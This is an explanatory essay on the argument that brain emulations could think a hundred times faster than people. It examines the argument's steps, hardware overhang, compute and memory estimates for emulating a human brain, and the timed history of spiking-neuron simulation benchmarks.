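# Could brain emulations think a hundred times faster than people? The speed-up argument and its limits

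## What the speed-up argument says

A brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that brain would. Nobody has built one of a human. In the usual proposal, technicians would scan a preserved brain, software would turn the scan into a model of its neurons and their connections, and a computer would run the model. Older texts call the result an upload. According to the speed-up argument, programs run faster on faster machines, so an emulated person might come to think faster than any living one. Programs are also easy to copy, so a group of emulations running at a hundred times the speed of a living brain could do centuries of thinking in a year.

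The word "emulation" makes a stronger claim than "simulation". Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that still supplies much of the field's vocabulary, say that a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causes that produce them, down to some chosen level of detail. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, keep the distinction and illustrate it with a diary. Train a language model on someone's diary and it will write convincingly in that person's style. Ask it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions and it will most likely make one up, because a diary holds far too little information to pin down the state of the brain behind it. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. (Neuroscientists also use "brain simulation" more loosely, for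 any computer model of neural tissue. All of today's models are simulations in that loose sense, and none reproduces a particular person's mind.)

Sandberg and Bostrom also give a formal version. Write $x(t)$ for the state of a system at step $t$, $I$ for its inputs and $O(t)$ for its output:

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

A second system, with rules $F$ and $G$, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs to within some tolerance. It emulates the first system if $F$ is also the same rule as $f$, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Brains probably fail the strict test, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and tiny differences in the starting state would grow. The roadmap therefore suggests a looser standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the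 brain's own noise.

Building a brain emulation doesn't require understanding how the brain as a whole produces thought. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) compares the job to porting software, because a programmer who knows the language can move a program to a new machine without knowing how the program works. The builder does need a good model of the brain's small parts, but researchers haven't settled how small those parts have to be. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from abstract information processing down to quantum interactions between molecules. When they polled experts at a 2007 workshop, most answers fell between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the chemistry inside each cell.

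The field is a long way from emulating a person at any of these levels. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, meaningful progress is confined to small animals such as worms and flies. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses, the junctions between neurons, is about a cubic millimetre. People have fully checked the tracing of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a researcher in the field finds it plausible that today's readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer, but expects it to take decades.

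### Why a program has a speed control

The $t$ in the equations counts steps, and the definition doesn't fix how long a step takes, so an emulation can count as successful in the roadmap even if it runs at a different speed from the original.

If a model updates its neurons after every 0.1 milliseconds of modelled time, a common time step, one second of brain activity takes 10,000 steps. A computer that completes 10,000 steps per second runs the model at the speed of a living brain. If the same program runs on a machine that completes a million steps per second, the emulated person has the same thoughts in the same order, a hundred times faster. The speed factor is the number of modelled seconds per clock second, so 1 is real time, 0.01 is a hundred times slower, and 100 is a hundred times faster.

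A living brain can't be sped up the way an emulation could, because its chemistry sets its pace. In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) pointed out that neurons switch fewer than a thousand times a second. He thought it unlikely that anyone would ever get them to the billions of operations per second of computer parts.

But the equations also include the inputs $I$, so an emulation's experience stays normal only if its surroundings speed up with it. At a speed factor of 100, an emulation listening to an ordinary telephone call hears one word stretched over most of a minute.

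### The argument in six steps

1. It is possible to emulate a human brain. Sandberg and Bostrom spell out what this assumes, including that a computer can calculate whatever in brain activity affects behaviour, and that below some scale the details stop mattering. Where that scale lies decides how much computing an emulation needs.
2. The first emulation runs below real time. That follows if its makers switch it on as soon as any machine can run it at all. It fails if the scans or the neuron models arrive late, when more than enough computing power is already standing by (a "hardware overhang").
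3. Better hardware then raises its speed past real time. How far past? The evidence here is the speed of existing brain simulations, the physical limits on chips and signals, and the bill. Ray Solomonoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two theorists of artificial intelligence, have suggested a feedback loop on top of this, in which fast minds design the faster computers.
4. Anyone who holds the file can copy it. The copying is easy, but it is much less clear what the hundredth copy of one person adds to the other ninety-nine.
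5. Fast copies do useful work in proportion to their speed and number. This depends on how much of the work has to wait for experiments, machinery and slower people, and on whether a mind stays productive through such a life.
6. So centuries of work fit into a year. Whether they do depends on how one adds up the years.

The conclusion doesn't depend on step 2. If the first emulation ran at 50 times real time, the centuries of thinking would come sooner and with less warning. Step 3 is too weak as it stands, because a speed factor of 1.1 is past real time but gives only about thirteen months of thinking a year. The conclusion needs a factor of something like 100. Moravec reckoned that computing had become a thousand times cheaper every twenty years since the start of the twentieth century. If that trend continued and an emulation's speed simply followed it, both of which are open to doubt,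 an emulation that began at a speed factor of 0.01 would reach real time after about 13 years and a factor of 100 after about 27.

The argument depends most on step 5, which even some people sympathetic to the idea have doubted. In *The Impact of Running People on Computers* (2013), the writer recalls being unimpressed by emulation at first, because thinking speed did not seem to be what limits good ideas. The essay argues that emulation matters a great deal, but largely because one could save a person at their creative best and run that saved state repeatedly on different problems, with speed as a bonus. Hanson's reservation is that most early uploads would work alongside ordinary people, on physical processes that run at ordinary speed, so being much faster might not repay the cost of the hardware.

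### Two ways of counting years

A subjective year is a year of modelled brain activity, however long it takes by the calendar. This definition doesn't settle whether it also feels like a year, though the natural first guess is that it does. Moravec's 1992 essay *Pigs in Cyberspace* starts from the same guess, that speeding up the computation has no subjective effect.

Subjective time can be counted in serial years, which a single copy lives one after another, or in person-years, which are the total over all copies. With a speed factor $s$ and $n$ copies, each copy lives $s$ serial years per calendar year, and the group lives $n \times s$ person-years.

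At a speed factor of 100, one copy lives 100 serial years in a calendar year. A hundred such copies live 10,000 person-years in total, but each still lives only one century. "Centuries in a year" is therefore true only of the group's total.

The total hides a great deal, as these four ways of reaching the same 10,000 person-years show:

| Speed factor | Copies | Serial years per copy | Person-years in total |
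|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 0.01 (under four days) | 10,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

A million slow copies could check a million separate documents, but none would have time for a task that takes one mind a month of connected thought. The single copy in the bottom row could work on one problem for longer than recorded history, but without anyone else's ideas to draw on.

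A hundred copies running at a speed factor of 100 would do 10,000 person-years of work in a year, as much as an organisation of 10,000 people, and plenty of organisations are that big. For a small field, the total would still be enormous. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so the copies would do twenty times as much work as all of them if every person-year counted equally. But no amount of hiring could produce a century of continuous work by one mind within a year.

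### Where the idea comes from

Moravec, a roboticist, had most of the pieces by the late 1980s. *After Life*, which he adapted from his 1988 book *Mind Children*, describes a robot surgeon who replaces a conscious patient's brain with a computer model, layer by layer. The computer has a control labelled "speed". During the operation it stands at "slow", to keep the model in step with what remains of the brain. Afterwards the patient turns it to "fast" and thinks a thousand times faster. The patient can also copy the program into other machines, which gives several versions of one person. Moravec adds that a month would now fill a subjective century. (A thousand months is 83 years. Authors in this literature tend to round up.)

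Hanson, an economist, extended the idea from one patient to a whole labour market. A copied worker needs no childhood or training, so the population could grow as fast as factories could build the hardware and lenders could finance it. Speed plays a smaller part in his paper. He says uploads could run "many times" faster than brains, and gives the example of a person 7 millimetres tall, with a proportionally small brain, who runs at about 260 times real time.

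Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the name "speed superintelligence" to a system that, in the summary of the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*, "could do what a human does, but faster". He distinguishes it from a collective superintelligence, which consists of many smaller minds and does best on tasks that divide into parts. Speed provides serial years of work, while a collective's work is more naturally measured in person-years. The two are not interchangeable. In the guide's example, someone sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one.

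Bostrom's simplest example of speed superintelligence is a brain emulation on fast hardware, in a passage that Milan reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds*. At 10,000 times real time, the emulation could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in a working day. These figures are roughly right if the emulation never rests, since four hours at 10,000 times real time gives about four and a half years, and eight hours at a million times gives a little over 900. Bostrom's best-known image is less accurate. A friend drops a teacup and the fast mind watches it descend "over the course of several hours". A one-metre fall takes about 0.45 seconds, which is an hour and a quarter at 10,000 times real time.

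Hanson returned to the subject in his book *The Age of Em* (2016), which uses "em" as short for emulation. He forecasts that most ems will be much faster than humans, that employers will copy them in whole teams, and that the cost of running an em will rise roughly in line with its speed. The argument has since become a practical proposal as well. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue about a plan to achieve human uploads before 2040, presents uploading as attractive because it could help AI safety researchers by running them faster, without having to make them more productive.

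Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, on joint work with Carl Shulman, comes closest to the full sequence. Salamon considers whether emulations could help to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) safely. She starts from the lead of about four years that the United States had in building the atomic bomb. If a project with such a lead got to emulation first, and its emulations ran at "a hundred, a thousand times speedup", the four years would become four thousand. That figure assumes a thousandfold speed-up. At a hundredfold, the lead would be worth 400 years of serial thinking. She lists copying as a further advantage of digital minds.

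None of these texts contains all six steps with the figure of 100. This version of the argument combines the work of several authors, and 100 is a round number at the low end of the speeds they discuss.

Few of these sources say that the first emulations would run slowly. Moravec's patient starts at exactly the speed of a living brain. Hanson allows that cheap hardware might make even the earliest uploads very fast, and Salamon's example assumes plenty of hardware from the outset. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, which compares emulations with a room in a Japanese cartoon where a year passes for each day outside, does mention a slow start. It says in a parenthesis that one could argue people will create early uploads as soon as hardware is barely powerful enough to run them, so those uploads will run far below real time. It then gives the opposite case, in which the hardware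 is ready long before anyone finishes scanning a brain.

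## Whether the first emulation would run slower than real time

Emulating a brain requires a scan of it, working models of neurons and synapses, and a computer that can run the result. According to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects emulation once computers and brain scanners are fast and cheap and the models of brain cells are good enough. Assuming that the first emulation will run slower than real time means guessing which of these will arrive last.

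### The order of arrival

If computing power is the last requirement to be met, somebody will probably start as soon as any computer can run the model at all. That computer will be among the largest in the world, so there will be a single emulation, slow and very expensive. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, expects plenty of warning, because smaller brains need less computing and researchers will have emulated animals years before they can emulate a human.

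If the neuron models come last, however, computers will have become cheaper in the meantime, and the builders can use the spare computing power (the "hardware overhang") to run emulations faster or to run more copies. Sandberg thinks such a breakthrough could come suddenly, perhaps after decades in which everyone else had dismissed the field. Hanson has likewise argued that an unexpected transition is more likely to come from a burst of insight.

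If scanning technology arrives late, there would also be surplus computing power, but few scanned brains to run on it. Sandberg suggests that those few might then serve as templates for many emulations.

The size of the surplus depends on the gap between two dates. Suppose a project's budget first buys enough computing for one real-time emulation in year $T_c$, and the scan and models are both ready in year $T_m$. If computing per dollar doubles every $d$ years, then in year $T_m$ the project can afford

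$$k = 2^{(T_m - T_c)/d}$$

times the computing that one real-time emulation needs. Moravec's trend, a thousandfold every twenty years, makes $d$ about two years. If the models are ten years late, $k$ is 32, which pays for 32 emulations in real time, or for one at up to 32 times real time if the program spreads well over that much hardware. If the models are ten years early, $k$ is 1/32, and the first emulation takes about half a minute over each second of thought. With a doubling time of four years, a ten-year delay gives a $k$ of less than 6. On Moravec's trend, a first emulation close to real time would be something of a coincidence, since $k$ stays between a half and two only if the two dates fall within two years of each other.

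The same reasoning appears in debates about artificial intelligence. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines an argument from Moravec, Solomonoff and others that computers will cheaply exceed the brain's processing power within several decades, that programmers will then need at most two more decades to write software with human-level abilities, and that human-level AI will therefore probably arrive before 2060. The step about software is the doubtful one. If writing the software takes longer, human-level AI will arrive later, but the world will have more computers by then.

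Sandberg, posting on his blog as Anders3 (2010), pointed out that emulation may have this problem too. Copying a brain doesn't require a theory of intelligence, but it still depends on neuroscience, and if the neuroscience stalls, "hardware overhang applies to brain emulations too".

### A hundred thousand imaginary futures

Sandberg's 2014 paper estimates the odds of the three orders. His program generated 100,000 imaginary futures, in each of which emulation arrives once the hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready. For each future, it drew at random the level of detail that an emulation requires (centred on detailed electrical models of neurons), a hardware budget between a million and a billion dollars, and a course for computer prices that fits the historical data and can level off. It also picked a year within the next thirty for serious work on scanning to begin, after which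 scanning takes about ten years, give or take ten. The time for neuroscience has a much wider spread, thirty years, because Sandberg saw no good way to predict how hard it will be to turn a scan into a running model.

If emulation arrives at all in this model, it has a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2064 and a 2.4 per cent chance of arriving before 2040. The odds on what comes last depend heavily on the price history used in the model. Sandberg's main run used data that Koh and Magee compiled, and an appendix repeats the run with an older series by Nordhaus.

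| | Koh and Magee's prices | Nordhaus's prices |
|---|---|---|
| Computing comes last | 56% | 32% |
| Scanning comes last | 8% | 17% |
| Neuroscience comes last | 35% | 51% |
| Computing never becomes good enough | 20% | 51% |
| Median date, if emulation arrives | 2064 | 2059 |

Changing the data set is enough to move computing from the most likely bottleneck to the second most likely. This is probably partly because Nordhaus's data give computers a worse long-run outlook. In many futures where computing would have arrived last, it now never arrives, so those futures drop out of the comparison.

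Sandberg also calculated how many real-time emulations a million dollars would buy when the first emulation arrives. If computing power is the last piece to arrive, the answer is at most one, and it falls to a thousandth of one if the project needs a billion dollars. If another piece arrives last, the densest cluster of scenarios stays below a thousand emulations per million dollars, but the top quarter reaches several billion. The most extreme scenarios combine a brain that turns out to be simple with a very late breakthrough, and Sandberg isn't sure how plausible they are.

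The model can't test the premise that the first emulations would be slow, because it dates the arrival of emulation from the moment the budget can buy real-time speed. In a footnote, Sandberg says that a project willing to accept a slower emulation might succeed earlier. The model's results are also only as reliable as its inputs, which Sandberg describes as his own guesses. Since 2014, more evidence has become available about how much computing a brain requires and about the state of the other two pieces.

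### How much computing a brain needs

Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that running a brain emulation in real time would take between $10^{15}$ and $10^{30}$ operations per second, depending on how much detail it has to include. Zanichelli and colleagues still repeat that range in 2025. On Moravec's trend, hardware would take a hundred years to improve by a factor of $10^{15}$. Nobody can say whether computing power will be the last requirement for emulation to be met without first choosing a level of detail.

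Once someone has chosen, the estimate is simple. Count the neurons and the synapses, multiply each count by the number of operations that one update costs, and multiply the sum by the number of updates per second:

$$C = f\,(N_n c_n + N_s c_s)$$

Here $N_n$ and $N_s$ are the numbers of neurons and synapses, $c_n$ and $c_s$ are the operations per update, and $f$ is the number of updates per second of modelled time.

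Zanichelli and colleagues work out two scenarios for simulating a human brain in real time. The less demanding one uses point neurons, which represent each cell by a single voltage. The more realistic one divides each neuron into five compartments, follows the ion currents in each, and includes short-term plasticity, in which synapses strengthen or weaken after use and recover within seconds. A model with several compartments per neuron takes roughly a hundred times as much computation as one with point neurons.

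In the five-compartment scenario, each neuron takes about 345 operations per update and each synapse about 8. A human brain has some 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, and the model updates them all 10,000 times per second:

$$10^4 \times (8.6 \times 10^{10} \times 345 \;+\; 1.7 \times 10^{14} \times 8) \approx 1.4 \times 10^{19}$$

Synapses make up 98 per cent of the total. They are cheap, but there are about two thousand of them for every neuron.

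The brain model requires $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ operations per second, which would take about 200,000 H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI. Each can perform about $6.7 \times 10^{13}$ operations per second without its circuits for multiplying dense blocks of numbers, which the model can't use because a brain's connections are too sparse and irregular. Zanichelli and colleagues compare the requirement with the peak speed of Colossus, a data centre belonging to the AI company xAI. That peak is about $10^{20}$ operations per second, seven times the requirement, but the comparison is too generous because the peak depends on those circuits.

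Even 200,000 chips would spend most of their time waiting for data. If each synapse takes up 16 bytes of memory and the program reads every synapse 10,000 times per second, the machine has to move about $2.7 \times 10^{19}$ bytes per second. An H100 moves about $3 \times 10^{12}$, so the machine would need about nine million chips, or perhaps 900,000 if the program reuses data efficiently. If this were the only way to run the model, computing power might well be the last requirement for emulation to be met.

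### Updating synapses only when spikes arrive

Neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, fire only about one to five times a second, so all but a handful of the 10,000 updates that a simulated synapse receives each second achieve nothing, because there is no new activity to process.

A program can skip the idle steps because what a synapse does between spikes is predictable. In the usual models, its state relaxes exponentially towards a resting value. If some quantity $u$ stands a distance $u_0$ from its resting value just after one spike, then after a quiet interval $\Delta t$ the distance is

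$$u(\Delta t) = u_0\, e^{-\Delta t/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that sets how fast it fades. The program can leave the synapse alone until the next spike, look up how long the silence lasted, and jump straight to the current value. One such jump, including the effect of the new spike, costs about 100 operations. Stepping through the same second costs 80,000. At one spike per second the saving on synapses is about 800-fold, and at three spikes it is about 270-fold.

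The reduction in computation for the whole brain is much smaller, because the program still has to update the neurons at every step as the currents in their branches change between spikes. These updates take $3 \times 10^{17}$ operations per second. At one spike per second, the total falls from $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ to about $3.2 \times 10^{17}$, a factor of 44, and the neuron updates go from two per cent of the total to nearly all of it. Some of this gain is lost in practice, because each spike reaches a couple of thousand synapses scattered across memory, the access pattern that graphics chips handle worst, and many of the messages have to travel between machines. An overall reduction of 10-fold to 50-fold seems reasonable, though nobody has measured it on a network of this size.

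### Memory sets the size of the machine

Skipping idle synapses saves computing time but not memory, because the computer has to store every synapse whether or not it is active. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses fill 2.7 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing the synapses alone takes 34,000 chips.

An emulation that can learn needs extra data for each synapse, which roughly doubles the total to 5.4 petabytes. Storing some of the numbers at lower precision reduces that to about 3.5 petabytes, or about 40,000 chips. Many synapses are very weak, and deleting the weakest might reduce the number of chips to 20,000, or even 10,000. No one has tried this on a detailed brain model, so we don't know whether the person would survive the deletion.

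Sandberg's model leaves out memory because in 2014 he thought storage would very likely be sufficient many years before processing power was. But Zanichelli and colleagues report that the main hardware bottlenecks for simulations on the scale of a mammal's brain are now memory capacity and the connections between chips, not raw processing power.

This weakens the case for a slow start, because a slow emulation needs as much memory as a fast one. Suppose the ability to learn doubles the computing as well, to about $3 \times 10^{19}$ operations per second, and skipping idle synapses then saves a factor of 25. Running in real time would take the arithmetic of roughly 9,000 H100s working at reduced precision. But storing the brain in memory takes 20,000 to 40,000 H100s, so a machine with enough memory would have two to four times the arithmetic needed for real time. The first emulation could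 then be the only one in existence and extremely expensive without being slow. Builders who were short of chips could keep part of the brain on cheaper storage and fetch it when needed, but the emulation would then run slower than real time.

These are calculations on paper, and simulations so far have done much worse. A 2024 simulation with as many neurons as a human brain, though much simpler ones, ran about 120 times slower than real time on 14,000 graphics chips. The connections between chips account for part of the difference between theory and practice.

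Still, if five compartments per neuron are enough, the world already has enough computing power for an emulation. The peak performance of Colossus is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, more than twice the number in the larger of these estimates. If an emulation has to follow the chemistry inside each cell and needs a million times more computing power, the hardware is another twenty doublings away, or forty years on Moravec's trend. Sandberg's model suggests that an emulation that has to track each kind of protein in the cell separately will probably never be feasible.

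### An emulation that can't form memories

In both their scenarios, Zanichelli and colleagues leave out long-term plasticity, the lasting changes in synapses through which a brain stores what it learns. Synapses strengthen or weaken over minutes to hours, and over days and weeks some disappear and new ones grow. A model without these changes keeps the synapses it had at the moment of the scan, so it would still have its old memories but would never form a lasting new one. It might hold a thought for seconds or perhaps minutes, as long as ongoing activity and short-term plasticity can sustain it.

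An emulation that could not retain new memories would be useless for the speed-up argument, however fast it ran, because a century of work on one problem requires a mind that remembers what it tried in the first week.

Including long-term plasticity only roughly doubles the computation needed, but nobody knows the rules it follows. Physiologists have described how particular synapses change under particular patterns of stimulation in the laboratory, but it's unclear whether those descriptions hold in a brain during normal activity. Testing this would ideally mean watching the same synapses in a living brain for days. The microscopes that show synapses in enough detail work on dead, sliced or swollen tissue, so they can image each synapse only once.

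Errors in these rules might be hard to notice at first. Sedatives called benzodiazepines and lack of sleep both interfere with forming memories, even in people whose brains are wired normally. An emulation with slightly wrong rules could pass every test in its first hour and then malfunction over weeks, as a person might on a drug that never wears off. At a hundred times real time, a subjective month lasts about seven hours, so its makers would at least discover the problem quickly.

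### The pieces that are missing now

Zanichelli and colleagues call today's models "severely data-constrained", and their survey makes clear that both the scans and the models suffer from this.

The original map of the worm *C. elegans* cost an estimated 16,500 dollars per neuron, while recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about 100. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams of several adult fruit flies. They have also imaged whole brains of zebrafish larvae, but are still correcting the computer's tracing. No one has mapped a whole mouse brain. At 100 dollars per neuron, a human brain would cost 8.6 trillion dollars, and human neurons are larger and more tangled than a fish larva's. Imaging alone would take twenty of the best electron microscopes about four years for a mouse brain, and a human brain is 2,400 times larger.

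More money would speed up imaging, because a thousand microscopes can work on a thousand pieces of the same brain at once. People still do much of the correction of traced neurons by hand, which took more than three and a half hours per neuron in the best-known sample of human cortex, but software may take over this work. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue until ordinary light microscopes can pick out the synapses, and it may be cheaper for large brains. It can also label proteins, which matters because electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse but very little of its chemistry.

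The models are in a worse state. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly they influence each other or how readily they fire. To work that out, modellers want a recording of the living brain's activity as well as a map of the same brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe such pairs as exceptionally rare. No method has yet captured the individual spikes of more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Many different models often fit the same recordings equally well, so researchers also have to stimulate chosen neurons and see what happens. The gap between maps and recordings will probably grow for large brains, since Zanichelli and colleagues expect maps of whole brains to become feasible while recordings cover only a small part of them. Most models also leave out neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole circuits behave.

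The worm *C. elegans* shows that a hardware overhang can last for decades without producing an emulation. The worm has 302 neurons, few enough for almost any computer to model, and biologists have had its wiring diagram for nearly forty years. BAAIWorm, one of the most advanced simulations of the whole animal, reproduces basic movements, but it can't learn because its synapses never change, and it doesn't correspond to any individual worm.

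Fruit flies are the next test, and they have attracted larger claims. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes emulation research, has a post on its website titled "No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded". Models of the whole fly brain reproduce the known behaviour of some of its circuits. That is a real achievement, but the models are far from being a copy of one particular fly with its memories.

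### Dates

Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, gives his own forecast in his essay for Asimov Press. If researchers first succeed with a brain of fewer than a million neurons, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s, for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the dates could slip by ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human. Sandberg's median of 2064 is well within that range, though it came from a different method and older data.

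Schons expects artificial intelligence to speed up parts of the work enormously. He doubts that these gains will multiply across the whole project, because it has dozens of interdependent steps, and many involve handling tissue, where chemistry limits the speed. His date may also make an emulated person seem closer than it is. The 2025 report says little about plasticity and sets aside whether an emulation would preserve anyone's personality, so a "convincing" human emulation in the 2040s might be a generic brain that learns nothing.

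If Schons is right that the hardware will be ready before the models, the first emulation probably won't be slow. Chips that could hold a five-compartment brain exist in 2026, and the models to run on them are at least twenty years away. Even if computing per dollar doubled only every four years, it would grow about 45-fold by 2048. The builders could use that growth to make the emulation much cheaper, to run dozens of copies, or to run it faster, to the extent that a brain model can use more chips. A slow first emulation becomes likely again if neuroscientists find that they have to model far more of the cell, because the models could then be ready a generation or two before the computers needed to run them.

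## How fast brain simulations run now

In theory, the largest computers of 2026 could already run a five-compartment model of a human brain at about real time. Nobody has such a model, but neuroscientists have timed many simpler simulations, which give some idea of how much of that theoretical speed computers reach in practice. Most papers report the "real-time factor", the number of clock seconds a computer needs to simulate one second of brain activity. It is the inverse of the speed factor, so a real-time factor of 20 is a speed factor of 0.05.

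### One patch of cortex, 2014 to 2026

The field's standard speed test is a model that Potjans and Diesmann published in 2014. It represents the tissue beneath one square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, and gives each neuron a natural number of connections, nearly 3,900. The neurons themselves are of a type that *Fast simulations of highly-connected spiking cortical models using GPUs* (2020) describes as one of the simplest that produce spikes. Each has a single voltage $V$, which follows

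$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - E) + R\,I$$

Here $I$ is the current from the synapses, $R$ is the cell's resistance, $E$ is its resting voltage, and $\tau$ sets how quickly the voltage returns to rest. When $V$ reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and the voltage resets. The program repeats this calculation for every neuron at each 0.1-millisecond step of modelled time.

When the model first came out, simulating one second took several minutes, a speed factor below 0.01. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews how rival groups then reduced that time. By 2018 a single graphics chip ran the model at 0.54 and a cluster of twelve servers ran it at 0.41. SpiNNaker, a machine built by researchers in Manchester from thousands of small, low-power processors to run networks of spiking neurons, ran it at only 0.05 because its software spread the work badly. A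 year later, *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) reported that the same kind of chip could run the model in real time, and had done so for twelve hours. Most of the improvement came from the software, though the researchers also changed the model's starting state, which had been causing a burst of spikes in the first time step.

Graphics chips came within five per cent of real time, then reached 1.4 times real time in 2021. Ordinary processors soon followed, reaching 1.5 times real time on one server and 1.9 times on two. (*Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (2021), which reports this result, uses "sub-realtime" to mean faster than real time.) Machines built from FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture, brought larger gains. IBM's experimental INC-3000 reached 4 times real time in 2022, and neuroAIx,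 a cluster of 35 FPGA boards in Aachen, reached 20 times in 2023.

The current record is 22.7 times real time, which means a modelled day takes about an hour. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) reports this speed on four commercial AI chips from the British company Graphcore. Each chip has 1,472 cores, and each core simulates about 13 neurons and keeps their data in its own memory.

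This history is the closest anyone has come to observing the sequence the speed-up argument predicts. The same model began more than a hundred times slower than real time, passed real time within seven years, and reached twenty times real time within nine. Better hardware accounts for a good part of this. The simulation program GeNN sped up from 0.54 to 3.7 times real time between 2018 and 2023 as its users moved to newer graphics cards. That is a doubling every 1.8 years, close to Moravec's trend, but the program also improved, and Senk and colleagues can't separate the effects of hardware and software.

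Progress has not been steady, however. The record rose 37-fold between 2018 and 2023, and has risen by only 11 per cent since then.

Neuroscientists have also set a target of a hundredfold speed-up for this kind of model. They want to study learning, which takes hours or days of modelled time, and they often need the result of one run before they can design the next. Senk and colleagues find that on ordinary processors and graphics chips, speed has grown with the inverse square of the size of the chip's features. If that continues, even a factor of 10 looks difficult without better algorithms. They are more hopeful about specialised machines. The chips in neuroAIx have 28-nanometre features, and by the same rule a version with features of about 12.5 nanometres, a size manufacturers passed years ago, would reach 100. But nobody has built that machine, and the extrapolation only works if communication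 between the chips speeds up as well.

### What the speed test doesn't check

A simulation passes the test if its neurons fire with the right rates, irregularity and correlations. The model's wiring is random but follows statistics from rats and cats, so it isn't a copy of any animal's cortex.

The test isn't even sensitive to the strengths of individual synapses. Senk and colleagues report that the correlations come out the same if every synapse in a group has the group's average strength. For a similar reason, INC-3000 could regenerate its synapses from random seeds whenever they were needed, instead of storing them. An emulation couldn't do this, because its memories would lie in the strengths of particular synapses. The benchmark's synapses also never change. Senk and colleagues expect long-term plasticity to lengthen the run times, and say that researchers still can't study it in larger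 models even with the best current software.

The timings also leave out some work that an emulation could not avoid. Schöfmann and colleagues, like most groups, switched off the recording of spikes for their timed runs, as the benchmark's rules recommend. An emulated person needs a continuous stream of input and output. (neuroAIx did record every spike, without losing any speed.)

Simulations of the fruit fly can use the real wiring of a small brain. An adult fly has roughly 140,000 neurons, about twice as many as the patch of cortex, so a model with equally simple neurons should run at around real time or faster on similar hardware. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a single graphics chip can now simulate an entire insect-sized nervous system. Chips designed for spiking neurons can be less flexible. Intel's Loihi, for example, limits the precision of synapses, the delays between neurons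 and the equations used to model neurons, so researchers may have to alter a model before it will run.

### Monkeys, mice and people

In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) ran a model of 32 visual areas of a macaque's cortex. Each area is an adapted version of the Potjans-Diesmann patch, and the full model has 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. It ran at a speed factor of about 0.067 on 32 graphics chips, one for each area.

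In 2018 GeNN ran the single patch at 0.54 times real time on the same type of chip. Each chip in the macaque simulation handles about two and a half times as many synapses, but the simulation runs eight times slower. The comparison is rough because the programs and the level of activity differ, but it fits the view of Golosio and colleagues that the main bottleneck for large networks of simple neurons is sending spikes between machines.

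The mouse simulation is much more detailed. In 2025 an American and Japanese team modelled the whole cortex of a mouse on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that then ranked seventh in the world. University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) describes a network of almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. (The website of Neulite, the program that ran it, gives nine million neurons.) Each neuron is modelled as a branching tree of hundreds of compartments. Anton Arkhipov, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire that simulating one second of brain activity took at most 32 seconds, a speed factor of about 0.03. He considers this impressive because even far smaller simulations with so much detail often run thousands of times slower than real time.

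The macaque and mouse models have nearly the same number of synapses, so comparing them gives some idea of how much computing power extra detail requires. The more detailed mouse model ran at half the speed of the macaque model and needed one of the world's largest supercomputers, rather than 32 graphics chips. It still has no plasticity, no neuromodulators and only crude sensory input. Arkhipov thinks a model of an entire macaque brain, with six billion neurons, would fit on Fugaku, but he stresses that running a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate".

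The human-scale simulation mentioned earlier was 120 times slower than real time only in its slowest run. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, preprint 2022, published 2024) reports that one simulated second took 118.8 seconds when neurons fired about 30 times a second, 78.8 seconds when they fired 15 times, and 65 seconds when they fired 7 times. Real cortical neurons fire more slowly still, so the last figure is the fairest, and it corresponds to a speed factor of 0.015.

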